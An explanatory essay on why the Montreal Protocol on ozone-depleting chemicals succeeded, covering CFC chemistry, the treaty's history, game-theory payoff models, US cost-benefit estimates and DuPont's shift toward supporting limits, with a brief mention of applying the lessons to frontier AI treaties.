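# Why the Montreal Protocol worked: explanations from game theory and their counterparts for AI

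## The ozone problem, the treaty and the games used to explain it

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is an international treaty that has ended nearly all production of the chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments adopted it on 16 September 1987, and every United Nations member state has since joined. Many observers regard it as the most successful environmental treaty, a judgement the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather and climate agency, repeats in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

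Scholars agree on most of the facts but disagree about why the Protocol worked. Some argue that the countries and companies that mattered most had good reasons to give up these chemicals anyway, so the treaty mainly recorded what they were willing to do. Others argue that particular clauses of the treaty gave governments reasons they would otherwise have lacked. The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to repeat the success elsewhere, including by limiting frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Negotiators can copy the Protocol's clauses into a new treaty but cannot recreate the costs and benefits that governments faced in 1987.

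### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. When there is less ozone, more of that radiation reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers began selling them around 1930 as refrigerants and later as spray-can propellants, foaming agents and solvents. They are not poisonous or flammable and hardly react with anything, which made them safe to use. The same stability makes them dangerous to the ozone layer. Rain does not wash them out and nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so over several years air currents carry them intact into the stratosphere.

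There, strong ultraviolet light splits the molecules and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), which leaves ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then meets a loose oxygen atom (O) and gives up its own:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is a catalyst. The second reaction releases it unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound. Bromine, which comes from the fire-extinguishing chemicals called halons and from the pesticide methyl bromide, works in a similar way and destroys far more ozone per atom.

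Ozone loss is much faster over Antarctica. Each winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps a mass of extremely cold air, and thin clouds form in it. Chlorine and bromine interact with the cloud particles in ways that allow ozone to be destroyed, according to a joint announcement by NASA and NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency (NOAA, 2026). Reactions on the particles turn inactive chlorine compounds into active ones, and the destruction begins when sunlight returns in spring. This creates the ozone hole, a region of severely thinned ozone that opens around September and closes by the end of the year. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, where 100 units equal a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. The global average is about 300 units, but NOAA's instruments at the South Pole recorded 105 on 17 October 2026.

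Within a year or two of its release, a CFC molecule may be anywhere in the world's lower atmosphere, no matter which country emitted it. So no country can protect the ozone above its own territory by controlling only its own emissions, and every country gains when another cuts its emissions.

The damage is also slow to reverse. CFC-11, once common in foams, lasts about fifty years in the atmosphere, and CFC-12, once the standard refrigerant, lasts about a hundred. Old refrigerators and insulating foam keep leaking long after production stops. The amount of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000, and WMO estimates that it has fallen only about a third of the way back to its level before the hole appeared. A government that agreed to cuts in 1987 therefore accepted costs over the next few years for benefits that would mostly arrive over the following century.

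### From the 1974 warning to a full phase-out

In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published a paper in *Nature* arguing that CFCs would reach the stratosphere, release chlorine and destroy ozone. They based this prediction on laboratory chemistry, and nobody had yet observed any loss. The public still reacted quickly, above all in the United States, where many buyers gave up aerosol sprays and the government banned most uses of CFCs as propellants in 1978. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), from an advocacy group called the Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development, charts the effects of the 1974 warning and the call for a boycott as well as those of the 1987 signing. Any account of what the treaty achieved has to allow for the changes that came before it.

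International action came more slowly. In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to cooperate on research and exchange information. It set no production limits, but it provided a framework for adding them in later agreements.

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by roughly a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted a loss of that size there. The finding made the talks more urgent but did not show what had caused the loss. When delegates met in Montreal in September 1987, researchers were still flying instruments through the ozone hole to test whether chlorine was responsible, and they published the decisive measurements only after the signing.

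The Protocol covered five CFCs and three halons. It required industrial countries to freeze their production and consumption of the CFCs at 1986 levels and then cut both by 50% before the end of the 1990s. For halons, it required only a freeze. The treaty defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Developing countries had an extra ten years to comply. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, after meeting the requirement that at least eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, ratify it.

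Halving CFC production was not enough to stop chlorine from building up. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end production in industrial countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. During those years the parties also added other chemicals to the treaty, including methyl bromide and the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which deplete ozone less than CFCs and which industry had adopted as temporary substitutes for them.

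The parties are still completing the phase-out of HCFCs, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes, while they cut back hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a later generation of substitutes. HFCs contain no chlorine and do almost no damage to ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties added them to the protocol through the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

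### The results so far

The Protocol has 198 parties, according to UN figures in allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). They are all the UN member states and a few others, such as the European Union and the Holy See. Of these parties, 176 have ratified the Kigali Amendment. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat reported that its head, Meg Seki, said at the parties' meeting in Kigali in November 2026 that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out.

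That percentage leaves out the large amount of ozone-depleting substances used as feedstocks, which factories convert into other chemicals such as plastics. The treaty exempts this use, and negotiators assumed that very little would escape in the process. The atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon says in an interview for *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years* (Winn, 2026) that production for other uses has "pretty much ceased around the world".

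Recovery will take much longer than the phase-out did. If present policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. These dates, which WMO quotes, come from the 2022 edition of the scientific assessment that WMO and the UN Environment Programme sponsor every four years. They are due for revision. The executive summary of the next edition is already out, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the full report for release at the end of 2026.

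Such dates have slipped before. The 2006 assessment projected that ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere at middle latitudes, a common measure of recovery, would fall to their 1980 level by 2049. The 2022 assessment moved that date to 2066, which happens to match the Antarctic ozone date but refers to a different measure. University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* attributes the delay partly to changed modelling assumptions and partly to higher-than-expected emissions from feedstocks, old equipment and unforeseen sources. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates that feedstock emissions alone, if they stay at current levels, could delay recovery by about seven more years, with a range of six to eleven, to around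 2073.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress because it also depends on the weather. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring and averaged about 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. Levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had hardly changed between the two years, but weak weather systems in August and September 2026 left the polar vortex unusually large and strong. The treaty affects how large the hole grows under given weather, and the evidence on this is favourable. NOAA quotes Paul Newman, a leader of NASA's ozone research, as saying that the 2026 hole would have covered about 3.5 million square kilometres more with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000.

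### One payoff table, several games

Reducing the problem to two countries helps show why this outcome needs explaining. Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and its simplest tool is a table of payoffs.

Suppose that countries A and B each decide whether to cut their production of CFCs. A cut by either country protects the ozone layer for both and is worth 2 to each. It costs the country that makes it 3. If neither cuts, both receive 0.

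| | B cuts | B keeps producing |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **A keeps producing** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If both A and B cut, each gains 4 in protection from the two cuts and loses 3 by making its own, for a net gain of 1. If only A cuts, A gains 2 and loses 3, while B gains 2 and loses nothing. B is then free riding, which means it benefits from A's cut without making one of its own.

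If B cuts, A gets 1 by cutting and 2 by carrying on. If B does not cut, A gets −1 by cutting and 0 by carrying on. A does better by carrying on in both cases, so carrying on is what game theorists call a dominant strategy. B's position is identical, so both keep producing and end up with 0, although each would have had 1 if both had cut. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the usual starting point for thinking about pollution that crosses borders. A and B cannot solve it just by promising each other to cut, because each still gains by breaking the promise.

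The dilemma arises only when the cost of a cut is greater than the benefit to the country making it (here 2) but smaller than the benefit to both countries together (here 4). If the cost is outside that range, or free riding carries a penalty, the two countries are playing a different game. The next table gives A's payoffs under two such changes. B's are the mirror image.

| Assumption | Both cut | Only A cuts | Only B cuts | Neither cuts |
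|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a cut is 3 (prisoner's dilemma) | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cost of a cut is 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cost is 3, and a free rider loses 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

With a cost of 1, cutting becomes the dominant strategy. A gets 3 rather than 2 if B cuts, and 1 rather than 0 if B does not. Each country would cut on its own, and a treaty would do little more than record that. Cheap substitutes for CFCs could produce this game, and so could a larger benefit. If the cost stays at 3 but each cut is worth 4 to each country, cutting is again the better choice whatever the other does.

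The last row describes a coordination game. Suppose a country that keeps producing while the other cuts now loses 2, perhaps because the other refuses to trade with it. If B cuts, A prefers to cut too, for 1 rather than 0. If B does not cut, A still prefers to keep producing, for 0 rather than −1. It is therefore stable for both to cut or for neither to. Which outcome they reach depends on what each country expects the other to do. Promises now matter, because A wants to cut once it is confident that B will. A treaty can supply some of that confidence by taking effect only when enough large producers have joined, since no country that ratifies early is then bound to cut alone.

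Real countries also differ from one another, which can make a bargain possible. Suppose A is rich and values each cut at 4, while B is poor, has more pressing concerns and values each cut at 1. Cutting costs either country 3. A cuts whatever B does, and B does not cut, so each gets 1. If B also cut, A would get 5 and B would get −1. A would gain 4 and B would lose 2, so A can compensate B and still benefit. If A pays B 3 on condition that B cuts, each ends up with 2. Economists call such a transfer a side payment.

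### Agreements that nobody can enforce

Within a country, people can escape prisoner's dilemmas by making contracts that courts enforce. States have no court that can compel them to join a treaty, and most treaties let them leave. A party to the Montreal Protocol may withdraw on a year's notice once it has been bound by the limits for four years. To last, a treaty must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each state prefers to join rather than stay out, and to comply rather than cheat, with no outside authority to compel it.

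This condition is demanding, as extending the example from two countries to ten illustrates. Each cut is still worth 2 to every country and costs the country that makes it 3. If all ten cut, each gets 20 minus 3, or 17. Suppose countries decide one by one whether to join an agreement whose members cut only if doing so leaves them better off as a group. Two members are enough, since each then gets 4 minus 3, or 1. Neither wants to leave, because the other would stop cutting and both would drop to 0. No other country wants to join, because an outsider already gets 4 from the two members' cuts and would get only 6 minus 3, or 3, as a third member. The agreement therefore stops at two countries, and the ten together get 34 out of a possible 170.

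A higher cost makes the agreement larger but leaves less to gain from cooperating. At a cost of 15, members gain from cutting only if there are at least eight of them, so eight join, and none can leave without causing the agreement to collapse. The ten together then gain 40 of a possible 50, but at the lower cost full cooperation would have brought them 170. Economists who study environmental treaties, notably Scott Barrett, have used such models since the early 1990s, and they typically conclude that broad membership is likely mainly where there is little to gain from it.

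Such models leave things out, most obviously time. Countries that meet year after year can threaten to stop cutting production if another country cheats. Between two countries the threat may be enough, but it becomes less effective as the number of countries grows. If one of the ten countries resumes production while the other nine keep cutting, each of the nine still gets 15. If the nine carried out their threat and stopped cutting, each would get 0, so the cheat has good reason to doubt that they would do it.

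By this standard, the Montreal Protocol should not exist in its present form, because every country is a member, it required deep cuts and it addressed a serious harm. Either the countries were never in a prisoner's dilemma over CFCs, or something in the treaty got them out of it.

### Five accounts of the Protocol's success

Two of the main accounts take the first course. According to one, the United States, then the largest producer and consumer of CFCs, stood to gain so much from its own cuts that they were worth making even if no other country followed. According to the other, DuPont and other large producers came to favour limits they had resisted because they stood to profit from selling substitutes.

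In the remaining three explanations, the treaty worked because of its design. One is that the ban on trade with non-parties turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game in which countries did worse by staying out than by joining. Another is that payments and later deadlines brought in developing countries that would otherwise have expanded their production. The last is that adjustable limits made deep cuts possible, because governments could start with modest limits and tighten them as the science became more certain and substitutes became cheaper.

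These accounts can all be true, and different ones can fit different countries at different times. They disagree about whether the Protocol worked mainly because the payoffs were favourable or because of the treaty's design. Universal membership does not settle this, because every game above except the prisoner's dilemma can end with everyone cutting. If the payoffs were decisive, the United States and the major producers would have given up CFCs on much the same schedule without a treaty. A Protocol without its trade ban, fund or adjustable limits would have stalled with fewer members or shallower cuts if the design was decisive.

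## The view that acting alone already paid for the United States

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the United States was never in a prisoner's dilemma over CFCs, because it would have gained from making the treaty's cuts even if no other country did. Sunstein builds on Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Barrett interprets the American payoffs the same way but gives more weight to enforcement and to leakage, the shift of production to countries outside an agreement.

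If this view is right, cutting was a dominant strategy for the United States, as it was for country A when a cut cost only 1.

### What the government expected to gain

Sunstein relies mainly on estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which he takes from Barrett. They compare the benefits and costs to the United States under the full treaty with those of making the same cuts alone.

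| Billions of 1985 dollars | Full treaty | United States alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | 1,352 |

Most of the benefit comes from preventing skin cancer deaths. The EPA projected that without controls, ozone loss would cause more than five million of these deaths by 2165 and more than 25 million cases of cataracts. If CFCs were cut by half, it expected about 200,000 deaths and two million cases of cataracts.

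Putting a dollar value on deaths takes two more steps. Economists first ask what people will pay to avoid a small risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $20 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $2 million to prevent one expected death. This sum is called the value of a statistical life. Economists then discount, giving less weight to benefits that arrive later. Discounting matters a lot here because most of the deaths lay many decades ahead. A benefit that arrives in a century counts for less than a hundredth of the same benefit today at a discount rate of 5% a year, and about a seventh at 2%.

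The economist Stephen DeCanio recounts in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003) that officials adopted a principle of neutrality between generations. Given that principle, he argues, any reasonable comparison of costs and benefits overwhelmingly favoured regulation. Sunstein describes the resulting discount rate as relatively low and sees some altruism in it, though only towards future Americans.

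A higher discount rate would have reduced the benefits, but they would still have exceeded the cost. Raising the rate from 2% to 5% divides the present value of a benefit a century away by about 18. Even if the whole $1,373 billion were divided by 18, about $76 billion would remain, more than three times the cost.

Other critics object to the health projections. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market advocacy group, argued in *EPA's 32 Trillion Negligible Risk* (2011) that EPA grossly overstated the danger in justifying its ozone rules of the early 1990s. But acting alone would have paid even if the true benefit had been a sixtieth of the estimate.

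Estimates for the whole world show a much lower ratio of benefits to costs. Building on a 1997 Canadian study, Sunstein puts the global benefits of the Protocol up to 2060 at about $1,130 billion and the costs at $235 billion, a ratio of roughly five to one. He counts 333,500 avoided deaths from skin cancer worldwide, far fewer than EPA expected in the United States alone. Part of the gap arises because EPA counted harms for another century, and skin cancer usually develops decades after exposure to the sun. EPA's very high ratios therefore depend partly on harms that would occur after everyone alive in 1987 had died.

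### What other countries' cuts added

EPA's figures supply three of the four payoffs that the United States faced, in billions of dollars.

| | Other countries cut | Other countries do not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cuts** | 3,554 | 1,352 |
| **United States does not cut** | no estimate | 0 |

If no other country cut CFCs, the United States would still gain $1,352 billion by cutting its own, with about $65 in benefits for every dollar it spent. For cutting to be a dominant strategy, it also had to be the better choice when other countries cut. EPA did not estimate what the United States would gain by free riding on them, but free riding could save it at most $21 billion. Free riding would therefore have been the better choice only if American cuts contributed less than $21 billion, or about 0.6%, of the treaty's total benefit of $3,575 billion. That is implausible because the United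 States was the largest producer and consumer of CFCs, so on these figures cutting was its dominant strategy.

The United States still had a strong interest in what other countries did. It expected benefits of $3,575 billion from the treaty, compared with $1,373 billion from acting alone. Other countries' cuts therefore accounted for $2,202 billion, more than three-fifths of the total, and added nothing to American costs.

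EPA's projections of ozone loss help explain why the share was so large.

| Expected loss of ozone | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50% |
| United States cuts alone | 10.4% | 49% |
| Full treaty | 1.9% | 1.2% |

If the United States had cut CFCs alone, it would have avoided about a third of the ozone loss expected by 2050 but almost none of the loss expected by 2100. Its share of global emissions was shrinking, and growing CFC use in other countries, especially developing ones, would eventually have outweighed the American cuts. Acting alone would have given the United States several decades of better protection, but only a treaty could make that protection last.

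Sunstein accepts that the treaty mattered, because some governments would have cut less or not at all on their own, and developing countries needed side payments. But he argues that the United States, which had the most influence over the negotiations, did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

### Acting alone before the treaty

In 1978 the United States banned CFC aerosols, except for essential uses, without waiting for other countries to act. Consumers had already reduced their demand for sprays by more than half. Congress had amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to let EPA regulate substances likely to harm the ozone layer, but the agency based the ban on the Toxic Substances Control Act. US production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95%. In the mid-1970s the country had accounted for almost half of world CFC use, and spray cans were the most important use, so the ban significantly reduced global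 emissions.

A few other governments did the same. Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018) dates Sweden's decision to January 1978 and describes bans in Canada, Norway and Denmark soon after. The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, adopted weaker limits in 1980.

These bans are good evidence that governments would act alone when it was cheap. Other propellants and pump sprays were easy to find, and consumers gave up very little. The bans are weaker evidence that governments would have made the 1987 cuts alone, since those had to come largely from refrigeration, air conditioning, foams and solvents. The United States made no comparable cut in those uses between 1978 and 1987. In 1982, members of its delegation to the ozone talks said that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. When the government began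 to support international controls in 1983, it asked other countries to copy the aerosol ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing.

Sunstein therefore overstates his case when he writes that the United States had essentially complied with the Protocol before it existed. The treaty measured cuts from 1986 levels, so the reductions of 1978 did not count. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that many countries reduced their CFC emissions before the treaty bound them, but these countries may have done so because they expected the treaty. If the United States government had been sure of a 65-fold return, it would probably not have waited until 1987 to restrict CFCs in products other than spray cans.

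### Whether the estimates drove the decision

EPA's final *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) for its CFC rule is dated 1 August 1988, more than ten months after the signing. In draft Senate testimony from May 1987, Claussen, an EPA office director, called the agency's cost-benefit analysis preliminary (Claussen 1987). To find out what moved the government, one has to look at what officials were reading that spring.

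The most important paper, Moore's *Ozone Background Paper* (1987), came from the Council of Economic Advisers, a small group of economists who advise the president. In it, on 15 May 1987, Moore proposed a paragraph on costs and benefits for a White House briefing. He wrote that a freeze on CFCs followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans already alive or born by 2075. He valued preventing these deaths at $1,328 billion in 1987 dollars and put the cost at no more than $13 billion, a ratio of about 100 to 1. A further cut of 30% would prevent another 78,700 deaths, worth $106 billion, but with a much lower ratio of benefits to costs.

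Moore called his total a lower bound because it left out cataracts, non-fatal cancers and all non-health damage. He also assumed that people would not change their behaviour, for example by spending less time in the sun, and that assumption raises the estimate. His total is close to EPA's figure for acting alone, but he was valuing the international protocol then under negotiation.

US negotiators were already seeking cuts of up to 95% when serious talks began in December 1986, so these numbers did not create the American position. Moore's paper appeared while officials were fighting over whether to keep that position. The EPA wanted strong controls, the Office of Management and Budget doubted that they were worthwhile, and some officials would have settled for a freeze. The Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan for an immediate freeze, an automatic cut of at least half, and the eventual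 near-elimination of the chemicals.

Sunstein argues that the cost-benefit analysis settled the dispute inside the administration. He quotes Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, who called the Council's study "a major break". Notes from those weeks for a meeting of the Domestic Policy Council, where cabinet members debated such questions, offer some support (Reagan Library 1987). They start from the aim that a policy's benefits should exceed its costs, and they describe the costs of inaction as "potentially enormous".

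In *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012), Reiner Grundmann, a professor of science and technology studies, draws the opposite conclusion from the same book by Benedick. He thinks cost-benefit analysis was not the reason the United States pressed for an ambitious treaty. He credits a coalition of atmospheric scientists and officials at EPA, NASA, NOAA, the State Department and the UN Environment Programme, which prevailed despite White House resistance. He also stresses political accidents, such as the election of Greens to the West German parliament, which he thinks weakened European opposition.

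The two accounts conflict less than Grundmann suggests. The coalition had set the American position before Moore did his calculations, so they cannot explain where the position came from, but they can help explain why it survived. The economists in the White House were the coalition's natural opponents. The Council admitted that it had started out sceptical, but its members backed a strong protocol once they had done the calculation.

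A more serious problem for Sunstein is that those economists told the president the United States could not protect the ozone layer by itself. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), talking points for a meeting with Reagan on 18 June, says that controls imposed by Congress or the courts on the United States alone would only put consumers at a disadvantage and make industry less competitive, while other producing countries "would get a free ride".

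That is how someone in a prisoner's dilemma would describe the problem. The economists may only have meant that a treaty was better than a domestic law, which EPA's figures confirm. But Moore had put a value on the treaty and not on unilateral cuts, and his colleagues presented unilateral cuts to Reagan as a loss. EPA's estimates are good evidence that acting alone would have paid, but not that the president's advisers believed it would.

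Two replies to Sunstein on climate policy raise broader doubts about reasoning from total national costs and benefits. Daniel Magraw was a US official from 1992 to 2001, when the government was deciding what to do about the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, he recalls that policy came out of bargaining among agencies with different duties and values, and that cost-benefit analysis played no strong role. His experience began after the ozone decisions, so it cannot settle what happened in 1987. Adler's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a reply to a later Sunstein paper on China and the United States, argues that groups facing concentrated costs or benefits often determine policy even when the nation as a whole would gain from a different choice.

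Orszag and Dinan, in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, agree with Sunstein that perceived domestic costs and benefits are important in countries' decisions to join treaties. Adler's objection is more useful for ozone because it predicts that national totals will mislead when a small, organised group bears much of the cost, as happened in Britain.

### Why the Nordic countries pushed and Britain resisted

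In *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994), the political scientists Sprinz and Vaahtoranta extended this kind of reasoning to all the states in a negotiation. They predict a government's stance from how much the pollution would harm the country and how much the country would have to spend to reduce it.

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
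| **Low cost of cutting** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High cost of cutting** | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers are countries that demand strict rules, and draggers oppose them. Bystanders have little reason to care, and intermediates want protection but find it expensive. For ozone, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta looked at national rates of skin cancer and measured the cost of cutting as a share of national income. In a later summary, *National Self-interest* (2002), they report that the ozone negotiations largely matched their predictions.

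The Nordic countries behaved like pushers. They had mostly fair-skinned populations and no CFC producers to protect. In 1983 Finland, Norway and Sweden submitted draft controls on CFCs to the negotiators who were preparing the Vienna Convention.

The United States fits this scheme less well. It counts as an intermediate, with high vulnerability and high costs, yet it sought some of the deepest cuts. West Germany, which counts as a dragger, also came to support large reductions. These mismatches arise partly because the scheme ranks countries against one another. The United States used a lot of CFCs, so its costs were high compared with other countries' costs, but they were tiny compared with its own expected benefits. Costs also change, and Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that governments accepted stricter rules as cuts became cheaper.

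Britain behaved like a dragger until after the signing, although it too stood to gain. We can estimate roughly how much by scaling down the American figures. If a country has a quarter of the American population and uses a quarter as much CFC, its cuts do a quarter as much for the ozone layer and protect a quarter as many of its own people. The cuts are therefore worth a sixteenth as much to it, or about $86 billion, and cost a quarter as much, or about $5 billion. Britain was nearly that size, so the benefits of acting alone would have been around 16 times the costs, well below the American ratio but still very high.

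British ministers disagreed. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest CFC producers, was British and had considerable influence on the government, and CFC exports brought in foreign currency. Britain still used CFCs in spray cans, so the aerosol ban the Americans proposed in 1983 would have imposed costs on Britain that the United States had already paid. The European public took little interest in ozone, and European officials thought the science was speculative and accused the Americans of "scare-mongering". Sunstein acknowledges that these officials may have misjudged their own countries' interests.

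According to Grundmann, the other members of the European Community outmanoeuvred Britain, which accepted the result after Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher took up environmental causes. By 1990 the Community wanted a complete phase-out, and ICI, the company with the most to lose, had come to see commercial opportunities in the substitutes. The evidence for the harm had also become stronger, although British skin was no more vulnerable to ultraviolet light than it had been three years earlier. The stronger evidence and ICI's new interest both affected how the British government saw its payoffs, but only the evidence concerned the health of the British public.

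The Nordic aerosol bans are harder to explain by national payoffs than British resistance is. The benefit a country gets from its own cuts shrinks with the square of its size, while the cost shrinks only in proportion to its size. On the American figures, a country less than about one sixty-fifth the size of the United States would lose by making the treaty's cuts alone. Norway, with roughly a sixtieth of the American population, would have barely broken even, yet it was among the first to ban CFC aerosols. Spray cans were cheaper to give up than other uses of CFCs, which may explain the ban, but Norwegians could not have expected it to leave them with much more ozone overhead. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's scheme does better here because it predicts support for international rules, and a small country gains from everyone's cuts under a treaty even if its own cuts achieve little.

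### Methyl bromide and the cost to American growers

The United States took a different position on methyl bromide, a pesticide that the parties added to the treaty in 1992. American growers injected it into the soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, and no single substitute worked as well for all these crops. Like CFCs, methyl bromide damaged the ozone layer and was covered by the treaty, but this time farmers bore much of the cost.

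US law required production and imports of the chemical to end by 2001. The parties to the Protocol later chose 2005 for industrial countries, and in 1998 Congress delayed the US deadline to match. Growers had complained that farmers in developing countries, including Mexico, could keep using the chemical for another ten years. In this case the United States gave up a plan to act ahead of other countries because they were not acting too.

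From 2005, industrial countries could still use methyl bromide where the parties agreed that a use was critical. For 2005 the parties allowed the United States about 9,550 tonnes, or 37% of the roughly 25,500 tonnes it consumed in the base year, 1991. That was more than all other industrial countries received combined. The American allowance fell to about 6,750 tonnes for 2007, 3,230 tonnes for 2010 and 235 tonnes for 2016, the last year for which the government requested one.

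This reversal fits the view that domestic costs shaped American policy, and it counts against the idea that the United States led on CFCs mainly out of principle. It is less clear that the costs had come to outweigh the benefits for the country as a whole. Adler's argument offers a simpler explanation. The growers were few and well organised, and they knew what they would lose, while the benefit was a slightly lower risk of skin cancer for a very large number of people. DuPont and the other American producers were the companies best placed to oppose CFC controls in this way, but by 1987 they supported an international agreement.

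## The view that DuPont and other producers stood to profit from substitutes

DuPont opposed limits on CFCs for more than a decade, then came out in favour of an international limit a year before governments adopted the Protocol. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain the change largely by the company's commercial interests. CFCs had become a poor business, and the chemicals that might replace them promised to be a better one. But few customers would buy the substitutes while CFCs were on sale, and only governments could take CFCs off the market. Maxwell and Briscoe also give weight to the alarm over the ozone hole and the threat of US regulation.

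### A market that only governments could create

In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of the CFC production capacity in the United States and nearly a quarter of the world's. The fall in aerosol sales, which the 1978 ban completed, left US producers with excess capacity. Their prices rose no faster than inflation for over a decade, and DuPont had to give its large customers steep discounts. European companies such as ICI and the French producer Atochem kept selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that US manufacturers lost about 20% of the world market because of the American ban.

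Substitutes offered better prospects, with projected prices five to ten times those of CFC-11 and CFC-12. Making them would require difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment, so only a few large companies could compete. DuPont was strong in research and expected to sell smaller quantities at higher margins.

A refrigerator manufacturer had no reason to pay five times as much for a chemical that did the same job as CFC-12. If CFC-12 were unavailable, though, the higher price would hardly matter, because refrigerant was only a small part of a refrigerator's cost. If a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of refrigerant, even a tenfold price increase adds only $18. Manufacturers worried more about having time to redesign their products and keeping existing equipment running.

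DuPont could not create this market by withdrawing its own CFCs. Suppose DuPont and a European rival each choose whether to keep selling CFCs or switch to substitutes. Each earns a thin profit of 1 if both keep selling CFCs, and 3 if both switch. If only one switches, customers buy from the other, which can raise its CFC price to just below that of the substitute and earn 4. The company that switched cannot recover its investment and loses 1.

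| | Rival switches | Rival keeps selling CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| **DuPont switches** | DuPont gets 3, rival gets 3 | DuPont gets −1, rival gets 4 |
| **DuPont keeps selling CFCs** | DuPont gets 4, rival gets −1 | DuPont gets 1, rival gets 1 |

Selling CFCs is the dominant strategy for both companies, so each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. They probably could not have solved it by agreeing to withdraw CFCs, because competition law generally forbids such agreements and other companies could have sold CFCs in their place. A limit that binds every producer removes the option of selling CFCs and leaves both with 3.

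A limit on CFCs could also raise profits before any substitute was ready, because restricting supply raises prices, much as a cartel does. Time's *Help for the Ozone Layer* pointed out that EPA's rule halving US production might bring CFC producers a windfall. Congress later took back part of that gain with a tax on CFCs.

### From resistance to support

In June 1975 DuPont advertised in the *New York Times* that it would stop making any compounds that reputable evidence showed to endanger health by depleting ozone. About two weeks later a trade magazine quoted its chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale", according to Greenpeace's *Du Pont* (1997). The company still took the possibility of regulation seriously enough to look for alternatives. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) puts its spending on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s at about $70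 million.

In 1980 EPA proposed extending controls from aerosols to other uses of CFCs. DuPont responded by helping to set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users. The pressure soon eased. The National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from well over 10% to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new regulation. DuPont then stopped funding its research on substitutes. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) reports that manufacturers at the time expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

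In its 1980 proposal, however, EPA had described continued CFC emissions as a significant and growing threat to health and the environment. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, argued that the Clean Air Act required the agency to regulate any substance it had found to be such a threat, according to a State Department document in the National Security Archive. When EPA did not act, NRDC sued, and in the settlement the agency agreed to a deadline for deciding whether to limit domestic production.

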